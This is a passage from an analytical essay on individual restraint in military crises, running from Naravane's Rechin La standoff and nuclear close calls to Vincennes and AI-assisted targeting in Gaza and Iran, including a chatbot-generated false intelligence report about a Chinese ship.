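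He then told Joshi, "We cannot be the first ones to fire," because that would give China an excuse to escalate and to call India the aggressor. Instead he ordered a troop of Indian tanks onto the forward slope of the pass, with their guns lowered to point straight at the Chinese. The Chinese tanks stopped a few hundred metres from the top. "It was a game of bluff and the PLA [People's Liberation Army] blinked first," Naravane writes. He says the Chinese stopped because their light tanks had no chance against India's heavier ones.

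The tanks advanced slowly enough to leave time for all these calls. They had covered at most about 500 metres in the hour before 10.10, which would take two minutes at 15 kilometres an hour. If they had driven up the track at that speed, the battle might have started before anyone reached the prime minister.

The slow pace also makes it unclear who backed down. Liu had proposed a halt before the Indian tanks moved, so the Chinese may have been testing the Indians and planning to stop anyway. ThePrint credits the hotline with averting a battle, while Naravane credits the tanks, and no Chinese officer has publicly explained the decision. Both could have contributed, since a crew that had heard about a meeting the next morning would have had less reason to risk driving on towards the Indian tanks.

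Naravane's order held back the artillery but put armed crews face to face, and a nervous gunner could have started the battle the order was meant to prevent. But it left the Chinese to choose whether to go further, and gave them time to stop.

### Who should have decided

The Indian news agency PTI published these passages in December 2023. They caused little trouble until 31 January 2026, when The Caravan's *Naravane's Moment of Truth* (2026), an essay by Sushant Singh, used the memoir to attack the government's handling of the crisis. On 2 February the opposition leader, Rahul Gandhi, tried to quote from it in parliament. The Speaker stopped him, and the house adjourned in uproar, according to Nagaland Post's *Rahul-Govt showdown over former Army Chief's book* (2026). Gandhi tried again the next day with a signed copy of the article. Rediff (2026) reported that after further protests the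 house suspended eight opposition members, seven of them from his Congress party.

Sushant Singh's main complaint is that an army chief should not have to assess the economy, the pandemic, American support and the risk of a two-front war, which are questions for a government. He contrasts Modi with Vajpayee, whose cabinet committee debated and approved the main decisions at Kargil. An opinion article in ThePrint called Modi's reply an "unprecedented abdication of responsibility".

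Defenders of the government say that Modi was right to trust the army. Two retired officers, A.K. Singh and Manoj Channan, argue that the army should have dealt with a few tanks on a hillside at a lower level of command and kept ministers informed (*Galwan decisions fell within military responsibility. Political class mustn't have been burdened*, ThePrint). They point to 1971, when Indira Gandhi set the aims of the war with Pakistan and told her generals that they did not need to clear operations with her. Karnad thinks the memoir reflects worse on Naravane than on Modi (*Rajnath Singh gave the right directive*, 2026). Another retired general, Raj Shukla, says that politicians always talk this way and that soldiers have to infer what they mean (Sharma, *'Politicians talk like this only, it's for the military to infer'*, 2026).

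Naravane has since sided with the government. In NDTV's *Ex-Army Chief Denies Being "Abandoned" During China Face-Off*, he says that leaving the matter to the army was "a very correct decision", that his orders were unambiguous, and that troops had always been free to fire if their safety or their positions were at risk. This is hard to reconcile with his memoir, in which he asks four people for orders and complains of being handed "a hot potato". He refuses to discuss the book while the defence ministry is reviewing it, and New Lines Magazine's *Penguin India's About-Face on Sonia Gandhi's Memoir Fits a Pattern* (2026) reported in September that the book was still waiting for clearance. The memoir is better evidence of what he thought that night, because it gives times and quotations, and he gave the interview during a political row.

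Part of the disagreement comes from treating self-defence and opening fire first as one decision. Soldiers could already return fire or defend their wire. Joshi was asking for permission to start an artillery battle against troops who had not yet fired on Rechin La, which self-defence did not clearly cover. The AIDEM notes that field commanders on the Line of Control with Pakistan routinely take such decisions, but on the Chinese boundary the army had orders to ask. Following A.K. Singh and Channan's advice to settle the matter lower down would have meant ignoring those orders.

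The critics therefore have the better argument about who should have decided. Modi lifted a restriction without saying what risks the government was willing to take. Ministers had also had weeks to consider the question, because they had approved the plan to occupy the heights, and the obvious Chinese response was to try to retake them. A.K. Singh and Channan themselves say that somebody should have war-gamed the situation beforehand, though they blame the army for not doing so. Vajpayee, by contrast, had told his air chief where the limit was before the first aircraft attacked.

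Still, the reply may have been less reckless than it sounds. Modi was speaking to the army chief, who knew the terrain and had already spent two hours looking for a way to avoid firing. A more aggressive chief could have taken the same vague instruction as permission to fire.

Naravane had been told to wait until 10.30, so he was following orders when he held fire before then. After that he had permission to fire and chose not to. His restraint was unusual in that he did not have to defy a superior or overrule an alarm, and he had a staff, a hotline and several minutes to decide. His subordinate, Joshi, wanted to fire but accepted his decision. The next hard choice would have fallen to the commander of the Indian tanks on the forward slope. By Naravane's account, that commander was free to fire if the Chinese threatened his position. He would have had only seconds to decide whether they had.

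## How much the four outcomes depended on individuals

Naravane and Petrov both held back, but Naravane, an army chief, was using authority his government had given him, while Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, was relying only on his doubts about a warning system. In the table below, Galwan and Rechin La have separate columns because different people held back in each case, for different reasons.

| | B-59, 1962 | Missile warning, 1983 | Kargil, 1999 | Galwan, June 2020 | Rechin La, August 2020 |
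|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who held back | Vasily Arkhipov, then Valentin Savitsky | Stanislav Petrov | Atal Bihari Vajpayee, then the pilots and troops who obeyed him | Soldiers on both sides | Manoj Naravane |
| Rank | Captains of the second rank | Lieutenant colonel | Prime minister; all ranks below | All ranks up to colonel | General, head of the army |
| Kind of pause | Doubted an attack; perhaps withheld consent | Doubted an alarm | Kept to a rule under provocation | Kept to the ban on guns | Followed orders to wait, then chose not to fire |
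| Time available | Seconds on the tower, longer under water | About two minutes before he telephoned | Weeks | Hours of fighting, seconds for any one soldier | About two hours, then a few minutes |
| Information missing | Whether war had begun | Whether the launches were real | How Pakistan would answer a crossing | Whether the other side would start shooting | Whether the tanks would stop |
| Rule kept or broken | Kept, going by the written orders | Disputed | Kept, though Tipnis loosened it | Ban on guns kept, ban on force broken | Kept |
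| Other barriers left | The officer with the torpedo's keys | Higher headquarters, radar, political leaders | Pakistan's choice to keep its air force out; American pressure | Few that night | The hotline; the Chinese commander's own choice |
| Strength of evidence | Fair for Savitsky's alarm, weak for a vote | Good for the alarm; mostly Petrov's word for his reasons | Good for the order, weak for the bomb at Gultari | Good that nobody fired, poor on who attacked first | Mostly Naravane's memoir, known from excerpts |

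Only the outcomes on B-59 and at Serpukhov-15 depended on a subordinate's own judgment. Rules and political orders accounted for much of what happened in South Asia, although Naravane made a real choice at the end of the evening.

The table also shows little disobedience, which weakens a popular idea about these episodes. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a Chatham House study of near nuclear use, argued that individuals have saved the day several times, "often in disobedience of protocol and political guidance". Petrov may have departed from procedure. On B-59, however, the written orders forbade a launch without Moscow's permission, so Savitsky would have broken them by launching.

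### What one person's choice can change

One person's effect on an outcome depends on how a likely replacement would have acted and whether anything else would have stopped the harm. The effect is (r − s) × b, where r is the chance that a replacement would have made the dangerous choice, s is the chance that the person actually there would have made it, and b is the chance that every later barrier would have failed.

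B-59 could have depended far more on one man than the 1983 alarm did, even though the evidence about B-59 is worse. Invented numbers can illustrate this. Suppose that half of Petrov's colleagues would have confirmed the attack, that he never would have, and that the later barriers had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. Having Petrov on shift then cut the risk of a launch by 0.05 percentage points. On B-59, the only known barrier after the captain's order was one man with a set of keys. If that barrier had a 1 in 5 chance of failing, and half of all staff officers would have failed to calm Savitsky, Arkhipov's presence cut the risk of a nuclear explosion at sea by 10 percentage points.

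Nobody can measure r after the event, but there is reason to think it was well above zero. Chatham House's later work on nuclear decisions describes "noise" in expert judgment, meaning that similar experts given the same information often reach different conclusions, and even the time of day can affect them. If that holds for duty officers, it matters who is on duty. Petrov was on shift because a colleague was ill, and Arkhipov was aboard the submarine because of the brigade's travel arrangements.

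### The case for luck

Weiner (2023) describes a habit of telling these stories as if deterrence "fails safe", meaning that when something goes wrong, calmer judgment prevails and the safeguards work. Weiner credits the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas with the alternative view that the accidents stopped short of disaster by coincidence.

Pelopidas (2017), in *The unbearable lightness of luck*, argues that overconfidence in the control of nuclear weapons is dangerous. He disputes the common assumption that the mere presence of these weapons frightens leaders into caution. B-59 fits his argument well, because the men aboard the submarine were very afraid and their fear nearly led them to act rashly.

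Scott Sagan, another political scientist, made a related argument about organisations in his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*. When a system is complex and one failure quickly leads to another, accidents will happen even if most people do their jobs well. Extra safeguards help less than their designers expect because they add complexity and can tempt each person to rely on the others.

Lewis and colleagues describe a case that illustrates this. In August 2007, a crew at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota took six cruise missiles out of storage without noticing that they still carried nuclear warheads. Three groups were then supposed to verify what the missiles carried but did not follow the procedure. A B-52 flew the weapons to Louisiana, and for 36 hours nobody knew they were missing. The US Air Force had already found similar carelessness on at least four occasions.

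The study lists 13 incidents of near nuclear use between 1962 and 2002, with causes ranging from a faulty computer chip to a research rocket that Russia mistook for a missile. Thirteen incidents are too few to establish whether luck prevented nuclear use. If each had a 1 in 20 chance of ending in nuclear use, the chance that none would was 0.95¹³, or 51 per cent. At 1 in 5, it was about 5 per cent. The record is therefore evidence against a risk close to 1 in 2 per incident, but it provides little basis for distinguishing a risk of 1 in 20 from 1 in 1,000.

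### The case for structure

Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and rejected the idea that luck had prevented catastrophe. He found that the people in charge of nuclear weapons had been prudent, with rare exceptions, and that the incidents ranged from not very close to catastrophe to very distant from it. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, suggests that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban missile crisis. By contrast, Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, called Petrov's 1983 alarm "the closest we've come to accidental nuclear war" (quoted in Nautilus).

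*Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)* (Pelopidas, 2020) covers much the same history as the work of Tertrais and of Lewis and colleagues. Tertrais uses "prudence" for largely the same thing that Lewis and colleagues call "human judgment", but they disagree about whether anyone can count on it. Lewis and colleagues ask how long it will last and whether it extends to every nuclear-armed state.

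Cunliffe (2022), an international relations scholar, argues that Petrov and Arkhipov were working parts of the Soviet military system rather than defying it. If Petrov had reported an attack, one of his superiors might have reached the same conclusion he did. If B-59 had fired its nuclear torpedo, Moscow and Washington might still have realised what had happened and stopped there. The argument about Petrov is strong, since radar would soon have contradicted the satellites. The argument about B-59 is weaker, because both governments would have had to make sense of a nuclear explosion among American destroyers, and stop the escalation, on the most frightening day of the crisis.

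Cunliffe also wonders whether growing up in the Soviet Union, which claimed to speak for all humanity, made the two men more cautious. Petrov himself credited his civilian education, which counts against this idea.

Deterrence is a broader structural explanation. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) describes a school of thought called the "nuclear revolution", which holds that nuclear weapons discourage escalation at every level because any crisis might end in their use. Defense Priorities, an American think tank, makes a similar case and adds that nuclear use has become taboo. Kargil is hard to reconcile with the strong version of this theory, because Pakistan's generals sent troops across the Line of Control a year after India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons. It fits a weaker version, in which the weapons did not prevent the war but gave both governments a reason to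 keep it small.

However, deterrence cannot explain why a false alarm ends harmlessly. Deterrence prevents an attack by convincing a government that the other side would retaliate. A government that believes missiles are already on their way is deciding whether to retaliate, and its promise to do so makes the false belief dangerous. In 1983 the structural protection came from radar, several headquarters and a cautious launch procedure.

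India and Pakistan also had outside help. Clinton pressed Sharif to withdraw from Kargil in 1999. During a ten-month standoff in 2001 and 2002, the two countries kept a million soldiers at high readiness, and Lewis and colleagues credit American diplomats with ending it by publicising a Pakistani promise to act against terrorist groups. Both governments had come to treat American involvement as a safeguard against escalation, but it could work only if the United States intervened.

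Arms Control Wonk's *Why No Mushroom Clouds?* (2019) sensibly gives deterrence some of the credit for the absence of nuclear war but warns that it has failed before and cannot be relied on alone. The structural case is convincing for Kargil and fairly convincing for 1983. It is weakest for B-59, where chance determined which officer was on the tower and a stuck searchlight gave him time to speak.

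### Which pauses become famous

Cunliffe points out that Petrov and Arkhipov are the only two people below the level of political leader whom the public commonly credits with preventing a nuclear war. Both were Soviet officers, and one explanation is that the Soviet Union's secrets came out after it collapsed, while the American state has never opened up in the same way.

In an interview published by Columbia University (2022), Pelopidas said that most known close calls come from the United States and Britain because researchers depend on declassified papers and on officers who are free to talk. He thinks the known cases probably understate the number and seriousness of close calls. Lewis and colleagues warn against assuming that China and North Korea have had no incidents just because none are known.

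The delays in these cases support him. The public waited about 10 years to hear of Petrov's alarm, 18 years for the report about Gultari and more than 30 for Savitsky's order. There may well be similar incidents that no witness has described.

Secrecy is only part of the selection problem. When an officer doubts a warning that turns out to be real, nobody counts the case as restraint. Most refusals are too ordinary to record, as when a sergeant tells a private to put the rifle down, or a watch officer asks for a second reading and the blip disappears. To find out how often discretion helps, a researcher would need a sample of all the occasions when officers had it, including those when they rightly acted at once, but no such sample exists.

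No one can observe what would have happened if these individuals had acted differently, but historians can reason about it. Lebow (2023) argues in *Facing Nuclear War* that careful counterfactual analysis of the Cuban crisis shows that the risk of unintended escalation was higher than most people assume. Such analysis can identify how few things would have had to change for the outcome to be different, but not how likely those changes were. Pelopidas calls an extreme form of this problem survivability bias. Scholars study a world in which the worst did not happen, and if it had happened, there might be no scholars to correct the record.

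### The U-2 over Cuba

On 27 October 1962, hours before B-59 surfaced, two Soviet generals in Havana were tracking an American U-2 spy plane across Cuba. They were Stepan Grechko, a deputy commander of air defences (not the Marshal Grechko who later questioned the submarine captains), and Leonid Garbuz, deputy commander of the Soviet forces on the island. Their orders were to hold fire unless attacked, according to HistoryNet, but some commanders thought this allowed them to fire if they sensed an attack was coming.

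Grechko said "our guest" had been circling for more than an hour and suggested shooting the aircraft down. The two men decided to ask General Issa Pliev, who commanded all Soviet forces in Cuba. According to Station HYPO's *Without a Warning* (2016), the general in charge of air defences could not reach Pliev and gave the order himself. Two missiles hit the aircraft and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson.

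The Soviet officers correctly identified Major Anderson's aircraft before shooting it down. The National Security Archive's *The Shootdown of Major Anderson* (2008) reports that the air defence radars had gone onto a full combat footing the night before, which American listening posts detected. The officers could therefore track the aircraft in real time, and they knew that it had flown over one of their cruise missile batteries. The *Memorandum from S. P. Ivanov and R. Malinovsky to N. S. Khrushchev* (1962) states that the aircraft was shot down to keep the photographs out of American hands.

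The generals lacked political information. A few hours after that memorandum, the defence minister told Pliev in the *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV* (1962) that he had been "too hasty", because an agreement to avert an attack on Cuba was emerging. TROSTNIK and PAVLOV were code names for the minister and Pliev. If the usual account is right, Pliev had not given the order. A working telephone line to Pliev might have helped Grechko, but a better radar would not have, because he already had an accurate picture of the aircraft.

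Kennedy did not order a retaliatory strike. This supports the structural case, since a check at a higher level of command held after a lower one had failed, but it was also another decision by one man.

### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian air force also used. Seven minutes later the cruiser fired two missiles at it, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues cite the incident as an example of algorithm aversion, saying the crew overrode a correct identification by Aegis, the ship's combat system.

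The official inquiry, the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), does not support that description. It found that the sensor data were accurate. They showed an aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a code of the type that civilian aircraft use. But military aircraft could transmit such codes too, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". The crew misread or ignored correct data, but they did not overrule a correct identification, because Aegis never made one.

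The mistake began when an operator pointed the equipment that reads identification codes at the airliner as it left the runway. The equipment did not follow the aircraft automatically, and for almost 90 seconds it stayed pointed at the area around the airport. It picked up a military code from another source, probably an aircraft on the ground, and the operator announced an F-14 fighter. Someone then labelled the track "F-14" on the large display that the senior officers were watching.

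A sailor checked the airline timetable and found no matching flight. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this partly to poor light, a change of time zone and the flight's late departure. One officer stood up and told the captain, Will Rogers, that the aircraft might be commercial. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge this.

Rogers did pause, but the information he received got worse while he waited. He had meant to fire when the aircraft came within 20 nautical miles, and his air-warfare adviser asked to do so, but he held off because the crew had detected no radar signals from it. Over the next two minutes the aircraft climbed from about 10,000 feet to almost 13,000, a reassuring sign. But a petty officer repeatedly reported that it was descending towards the ship, and the adviser passed this on without looking at the readout on his own console. Rogers fired when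 the aircraft was about 10 miles away.

Reviewers disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last one may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that it was decisive, given the unanswered warnings and the short time available, and he placed most of the blame on Iran. The inquiry recommended no punishment, but its investigators still thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in his combat system.

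### Three reviewers and one summary

Several people on and around *Vincennes* could have caught the error. Three other crew members supported the report that the aircraft was descending, but Crowe noted that they may not have reached that view independently. The admiral commanding the task force agreed by radio to the engagement, provided the ship warned the aircraft first. He had no live data of his own and could not check what *Vincennes* told him.

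The captain of the *Sides*, a nearby frigate with its own radar, judged that the aircraft was no threat, and two of his crew thought it was carrying pilgrims. The published indicators that Rogers recalled weighing do not include the captain's assessment.

A simple calculation shows why the frigate's view was worth more than the others. Suppose three reviewers must approve a report, and each approves a false one 20 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three will approve a false report 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they all rely on the same faulty summary, whatever misleads one will probably mislead the rest, and the chance that all three approve a false report approaches 20 per cent.

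Real reviewers are usually only partly independent. If n reviewers all depend entirely on the same summary in a share c of cases and judge independently in the rest, the chance that a false report gets through is 0.2c + (1 − c) × 0.2ⁿ.

| Share of cases with a common summary | Three reviewers | Ten reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | Almost 0% |
| 10% | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 10.4% | 10.0% |
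| All | 20% | 20% |

Three reviewers who depend on a common summary in even one case in ten pass more than three times as many false reports as they would if they were fully independent. Adding seven more reviewers lowers the rate only from 2.7 to 2.0 per cent, whereas keeping three and halving the share of cases in which they depend on the summary lowers it to 1.8 per cent.

The number of people who approve a decision can therefore be a misleading measure of how well it was checked, as the number of checks inside Petrov's computer would have been. On *Vincennes*, everyone who read "F-14" on the large display was relying on one operator's mistake. One radar on another ship can be a better safeguard than many people reading the same display.

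Independent reviewers also block more true warnings. If each of the three wrongly rejects a true warning 10 per cent of the time, and all must agree, together they block 27 per cent of true warnings. Reviewers who shared a summary would block only about 10 per cent. This is a small-scale example of Feaver's always/never dilemma. Requiring just two of three independent reviewers to agree would reduce the blocked warnings to 2.8 per cent but let through 10.4 per cent of the false ones.

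## AI targeting and intelligence in Gaza and Iran

In Gaza and Iran, Israeli and American staff used AI to produce targets by the hundred or the thousand, whereas the crew of *Vincennes* had one aircraft to identify. Israel's army used a system called Lavender to pick out suspected militants, and the United States used the Maven Smart System to find and process targets in Iran. During the Iran war, an American analyst also used a chatbot to prepare a report that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons, and American forces got ready to board it.

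Most public information about these cases comes from journalists quoting unnamed officers and officials. Neither army has published records showing how long anyone spent on a decision.

### Lavender

The Israeli army's Lavender software estimated which people in Gaza belonged to the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* described it in April 2024 after interviewing six Israeli intelligence officers. By their account, the software learned from data about known militants and looked for similar patterns in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people. It gave each person a score from 1 to 100, which could rise if they shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changed phones or addresses. Commanders set the minimum score for the army to treat someone as a target, and early in the war the list grew to as many as 37,000 people.

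An officer still had to approve each name. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90 per cent correct. After that, the officers said, the army let them accept names without examining why the software had chosen them. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, says the report describes a "rubber stamp" on a system that was wrong up to 10 per cent of the time.

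A 20-second check of this kind can catch only cases where the software has flagged a woman. It would not reveal that a flagged man had the same name as a militant, had acquired a militant's old phone, or worked for the police.

The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It said the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to check independently that each target was lawful. A program that cross-references data and then ranks people could fit both the original claim and the army's account, so the important disagreement is about how much checking the analysts did.

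Kahn and colleagues think the reports that decisions took seconds were probably wrong. They cite later reporting by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin and argue that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders accepted as part of its rules of engagement. They make this argument in a footnote and do not say how long the checks took. But the two accounts overlap on the commanders' role, because the officers who spoke to *+972* also described superiors lowering the required score when they wanted more targets.

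The table below uses invented numbers to show how much depends on that choice. The software is the same in every row.

| Lowest score accepted | People flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10,000 | 300 | 3% |
| 80 | 20,000 | 1,000 | 5% |
| 70 | 35,000 | 3,500 | 10% |

Lowering the required score from 80 to 70 adds 15,000 people to the list, of whom 2,500, or one in six, are not militants. The list as a whole is still 90 per cent correct, so a commander who sees only that figure may not realise that the error rate is higher among the people added.

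The required score also affects how long officers can spend on each name. Suppose 20 officers each work eight hours a day. At ten minutes a name, they need about 10 days to check the list of 10,000 and about 36 days to check the list of 35,000. At 20 seconds a name, they can check the longer list in little more than a day. If their superiors want targets at once, a lower required score gives the officers more doubtful cases and less time for each. If officers hurried their approvals, the commanders' choice of score may have contributed, as well as the officers' own failings.

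Vajpayee decided before the first air attack at Kargil that no aircraft could cross the Line of Control, and his pilots had to follow that rule. Israeli commanders also set a rule in advance for their subordinates, but theirs was about how much doubt was acceptable before an attack. The best time to pause was probably when somebody read that one name in ten was wrong and had to decide whether that was good enough. A commander who raised the required score could have taken thousands of people off the list, while an officer who later spent an hour on a single file could have spared one person.

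### The Maven Smart System

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to have computers find objects in drone video. The Maven Smart System, built by the American company Palantir, grew out of that work. *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) describes it as a platform that analyses data from satellites, drones, radars, other sensors and intelligence reports to identify potential targets. The Pentagon made it a "program of record" in March 2026, a status meant to secure its funding.

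In such a system, software marks a possible vehicle, launcher or building in an image and places it on a map with other intelligence about the same spot. An analyst decides whether the identification is right and proposes the object as a target. Other staff check it against lists of protected sites. The remaining steps, as in Rosen and Anderson-Samways's hypothetical strike, are an estimate of civilian harm, a choice of weapon and a commander's approval. The analyst, the reviewers and the commander can each stop the process. Most public attention goes to the commander's approval, although the analyst works most directly with the evidence.

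An early case shows that a correct detection can still contribute to a disputed killing. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. According to *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), most surveillance was focused on the compound, and Maven detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said the three were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

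Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but it could not show who was inside or why they were there. During a raid, an unexpected vehicle heading through the village could look like reinforcements, and the commander had to protect troops on the ground. But without the detection, nobody would have had to make a decision about that vehicle. Better sensors give officers more things to judge, and some will be ambiguous.

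The best-known figure about Maven is that the XVIII Airborne Corps used 20 people for work that had taken some 2,000 in Iraq. Kahn and colleagues add that the corps cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. Since 2,000 divided by 20 is also 100, they may mean labour saved rather than elapsed time. Either way, the figure measures productivity and does not show how often either group chose a wrong target, or how many mistakes the other 1,980 people would have caught.

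In 2024 an American targeting officer told Bloomberg that he could approve about 80 targets an hour with Maven and about 30 without it. At those rates, the time per target falls from two minutes to 45 seconds. He described the gain as a larger number of targets, though he could also have used the software to review each target more carefully in the same two minutes.

In the war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, the US military used Maven on a much larger scale. Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, which cites Reuters. Keating, citing Bloomberg, reports that Maven enabled American forces to strike 1,000 targets in a coordinated barrage on the first day.

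A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but people may have had longer to decide on each one. Twenty teams sharing the work equally would have almost half an hour per target. Planners can also choose fixed targets, such as airfields and headquarters, weeks or months before the opening attack of a war. For these targets, the time just before the launch matters less than whether somebody checked the file again before the attack.

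Mobile launchers leave analysts much less time because they may drive away within minutes, so an analyst who asks for another satellite image may lose the target. Witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval might not be enough to ensure control, because AI targeting leaves less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their warning applies most clearly to mobile launchers.

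Supporters of Maven argue that it protects civilians by making attacks more accurate. Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), an analysis of early American use of military AI in Somalia, found no evidence that it reduced harm and that civilian harm rose after its introduction. The rise alone does not prove that the software caused the harm, because the number of strikes and the rules governing them can change in the same period. However, the findings put the burden on the Pentagon to show that the promised benefit exists.

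### The school at Minab

On the first day of the Iran war, a strike on an elementary school in the town of Minab killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The US military has not formally accepted responsibility, though Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, says that American military databases still listed the school as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

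Outdated information is therefore the likely cause. Maven's contribution is much less clear, and the Pentagon has not published its investigation. The software may only have passed a bad database entry to a pilot or missile crew, as a clerk with a paper file could have done. It may have made the error more likely by letting planners prepare so many targets that nobody examined this one closely. Or the entry may have looked more current on Maven's display than it was. These explanations could all be partly true.

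The United States made a similar error without modern AI. In May 1999, during the Kosovo war, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The CIA had proposed the target, believing the building housed a Yugoslav arms agency. Reviewers found no problem because the military databases they checked still gave the embassy's old address. One intelligence officer doubted the location and told colleagues, but the attack went ahead.

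Attacking more targets leads to more mistaken strikes on average, even if staff check each target as carefully as before. Suppose one target file in 1,000 contains an undetected error serious enough to send a bomb to the wrong place. On a day with 50 targets, the chance of at least one such attack is about 5 per cent. On a day with 1,000, it is about 63 per cent, and across 13,500 strikes, about 13.5 such attacks would be expected. A military that attacks 20 times as many targets a day must cut its error rate to one-twentieth to keep the expected daily number of mistakes the same.

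Verifying targets takes labour, which Maven is supposed to save. If an analyst needs 30 minutes to compare a file with recent images, local maps and social media, 1,000 files need 500 hours of work. That is 15 minutes each for 2,000 people, but 25 hours each for 20 people, which is longer than the day of the attacks. These team sizes are illustrative, because the staff numbers for the Iran war are not public. On these assumptions, a small team could process a target list quickly and still be far too small to verify it.

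After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building is civilian or military. The military also added more publicly available information and tightened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before an attack. These changes are sensible because a school may be easy to recognise from a local website or a photograph of children in a yard, even when it is listed in a classified database as a barracks.

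Maven still cannot correct outdated entries in the authoritative databases. According to The Yeshiva World, some defence officials and outside experts still fear that bad intelligence could lead to deadly errors. Maven's warnings may also lead analysts to look harder at flagged files but stop checking the rest, which is the second form of automation bias. Experiments on people using such software give some idea of how often this happens.

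Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not choose or remove targets by itself and that human commanders decide whether to strike. This matters for assigning responsibility, but human approval would not have been enough to prevent the error at Minab, because a commander relying on the database would have believed that the building belonged to the Revolutionary Guards. Nobody has publicly established whether anyone questioned the target before the strike.

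### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, an intelligence report circulating in the US military identified a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode on CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Their account relies on four anonymous sources. Two said that armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and two said that military aircraft were already in the air.

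An analyst at Special Operations Command had prepared the report with a chatbot. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the analyst asked the chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined publicly available information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which the military circulated.

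The second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first. Readers, at least those who have used chatbots, are likely to have some doubt about a claim in a chat window, but the same claim in the usual report format looks as if a trained person has weighed the sources. A reader who learned that the report drew on both intercepts and public information might also have assumed that both kinds of evidence supported the conclusion about the cargo, when only the chatbot had drawn it.

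Officials reexamined the report just before the planned operation, found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the boarding. The ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

Nobody has publicly identified these officials or explained why they checked the report. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a special operations analyst with finding the error, but this seems to be a misreading. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes a passage from CNN's story in which the analyst wrote the report and other officials "dug deeper" into it. Keating notes that CNN's story does not explain exactly how they discovered the mistake.

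The missing explanation matters because it would show whether procedure or luck stopped the boarding. If a routine review before any boarding requires someone to trace a report back to its original sources, the system worked, though very late. If one official happened to have a bad feeling about the report, a colleague on the next shift might have let the boarding go ahead. The public evidence about the ship cannot settle the question, which is also disputed throughout the history of nuclear close calls.

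CNN could not learn what the ship was actually carrying. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, says CNN also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that Central Command did not immediately respond either. Four sources agree on the main story, which makes it fairly credible, but they may all have heard parts of it from the same colleagues.

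One source said that the report "almost started a war". That is possible, but boarding the ship would more probably have caused a serious diplomatic crisis first. In a close precedent from the summer of 1993, the United States accused the Chinese container ship *Yinhe* of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American ships and aircraft followed it for weeks before inspectors searched it in the Saudi port of Dammam, with American experts present, and did not find the chemicals. China was furious, but neither side opened fire. The danger was greater in 2026 in at least one respect, because the boarding team would have approached the ship in the middle of a regional war, and a crew member or a nervous marine could have turned a search into a fight.

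The *Yinhe* incident also supports a point made by Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution. She told Keating that there had always been bad intelligence officers, who did not tell colleagues how uncertain their information was or even ask where it came from. "With AI, it's so much easier to be confident in the assessment," she said, and harder to see where the data came from.

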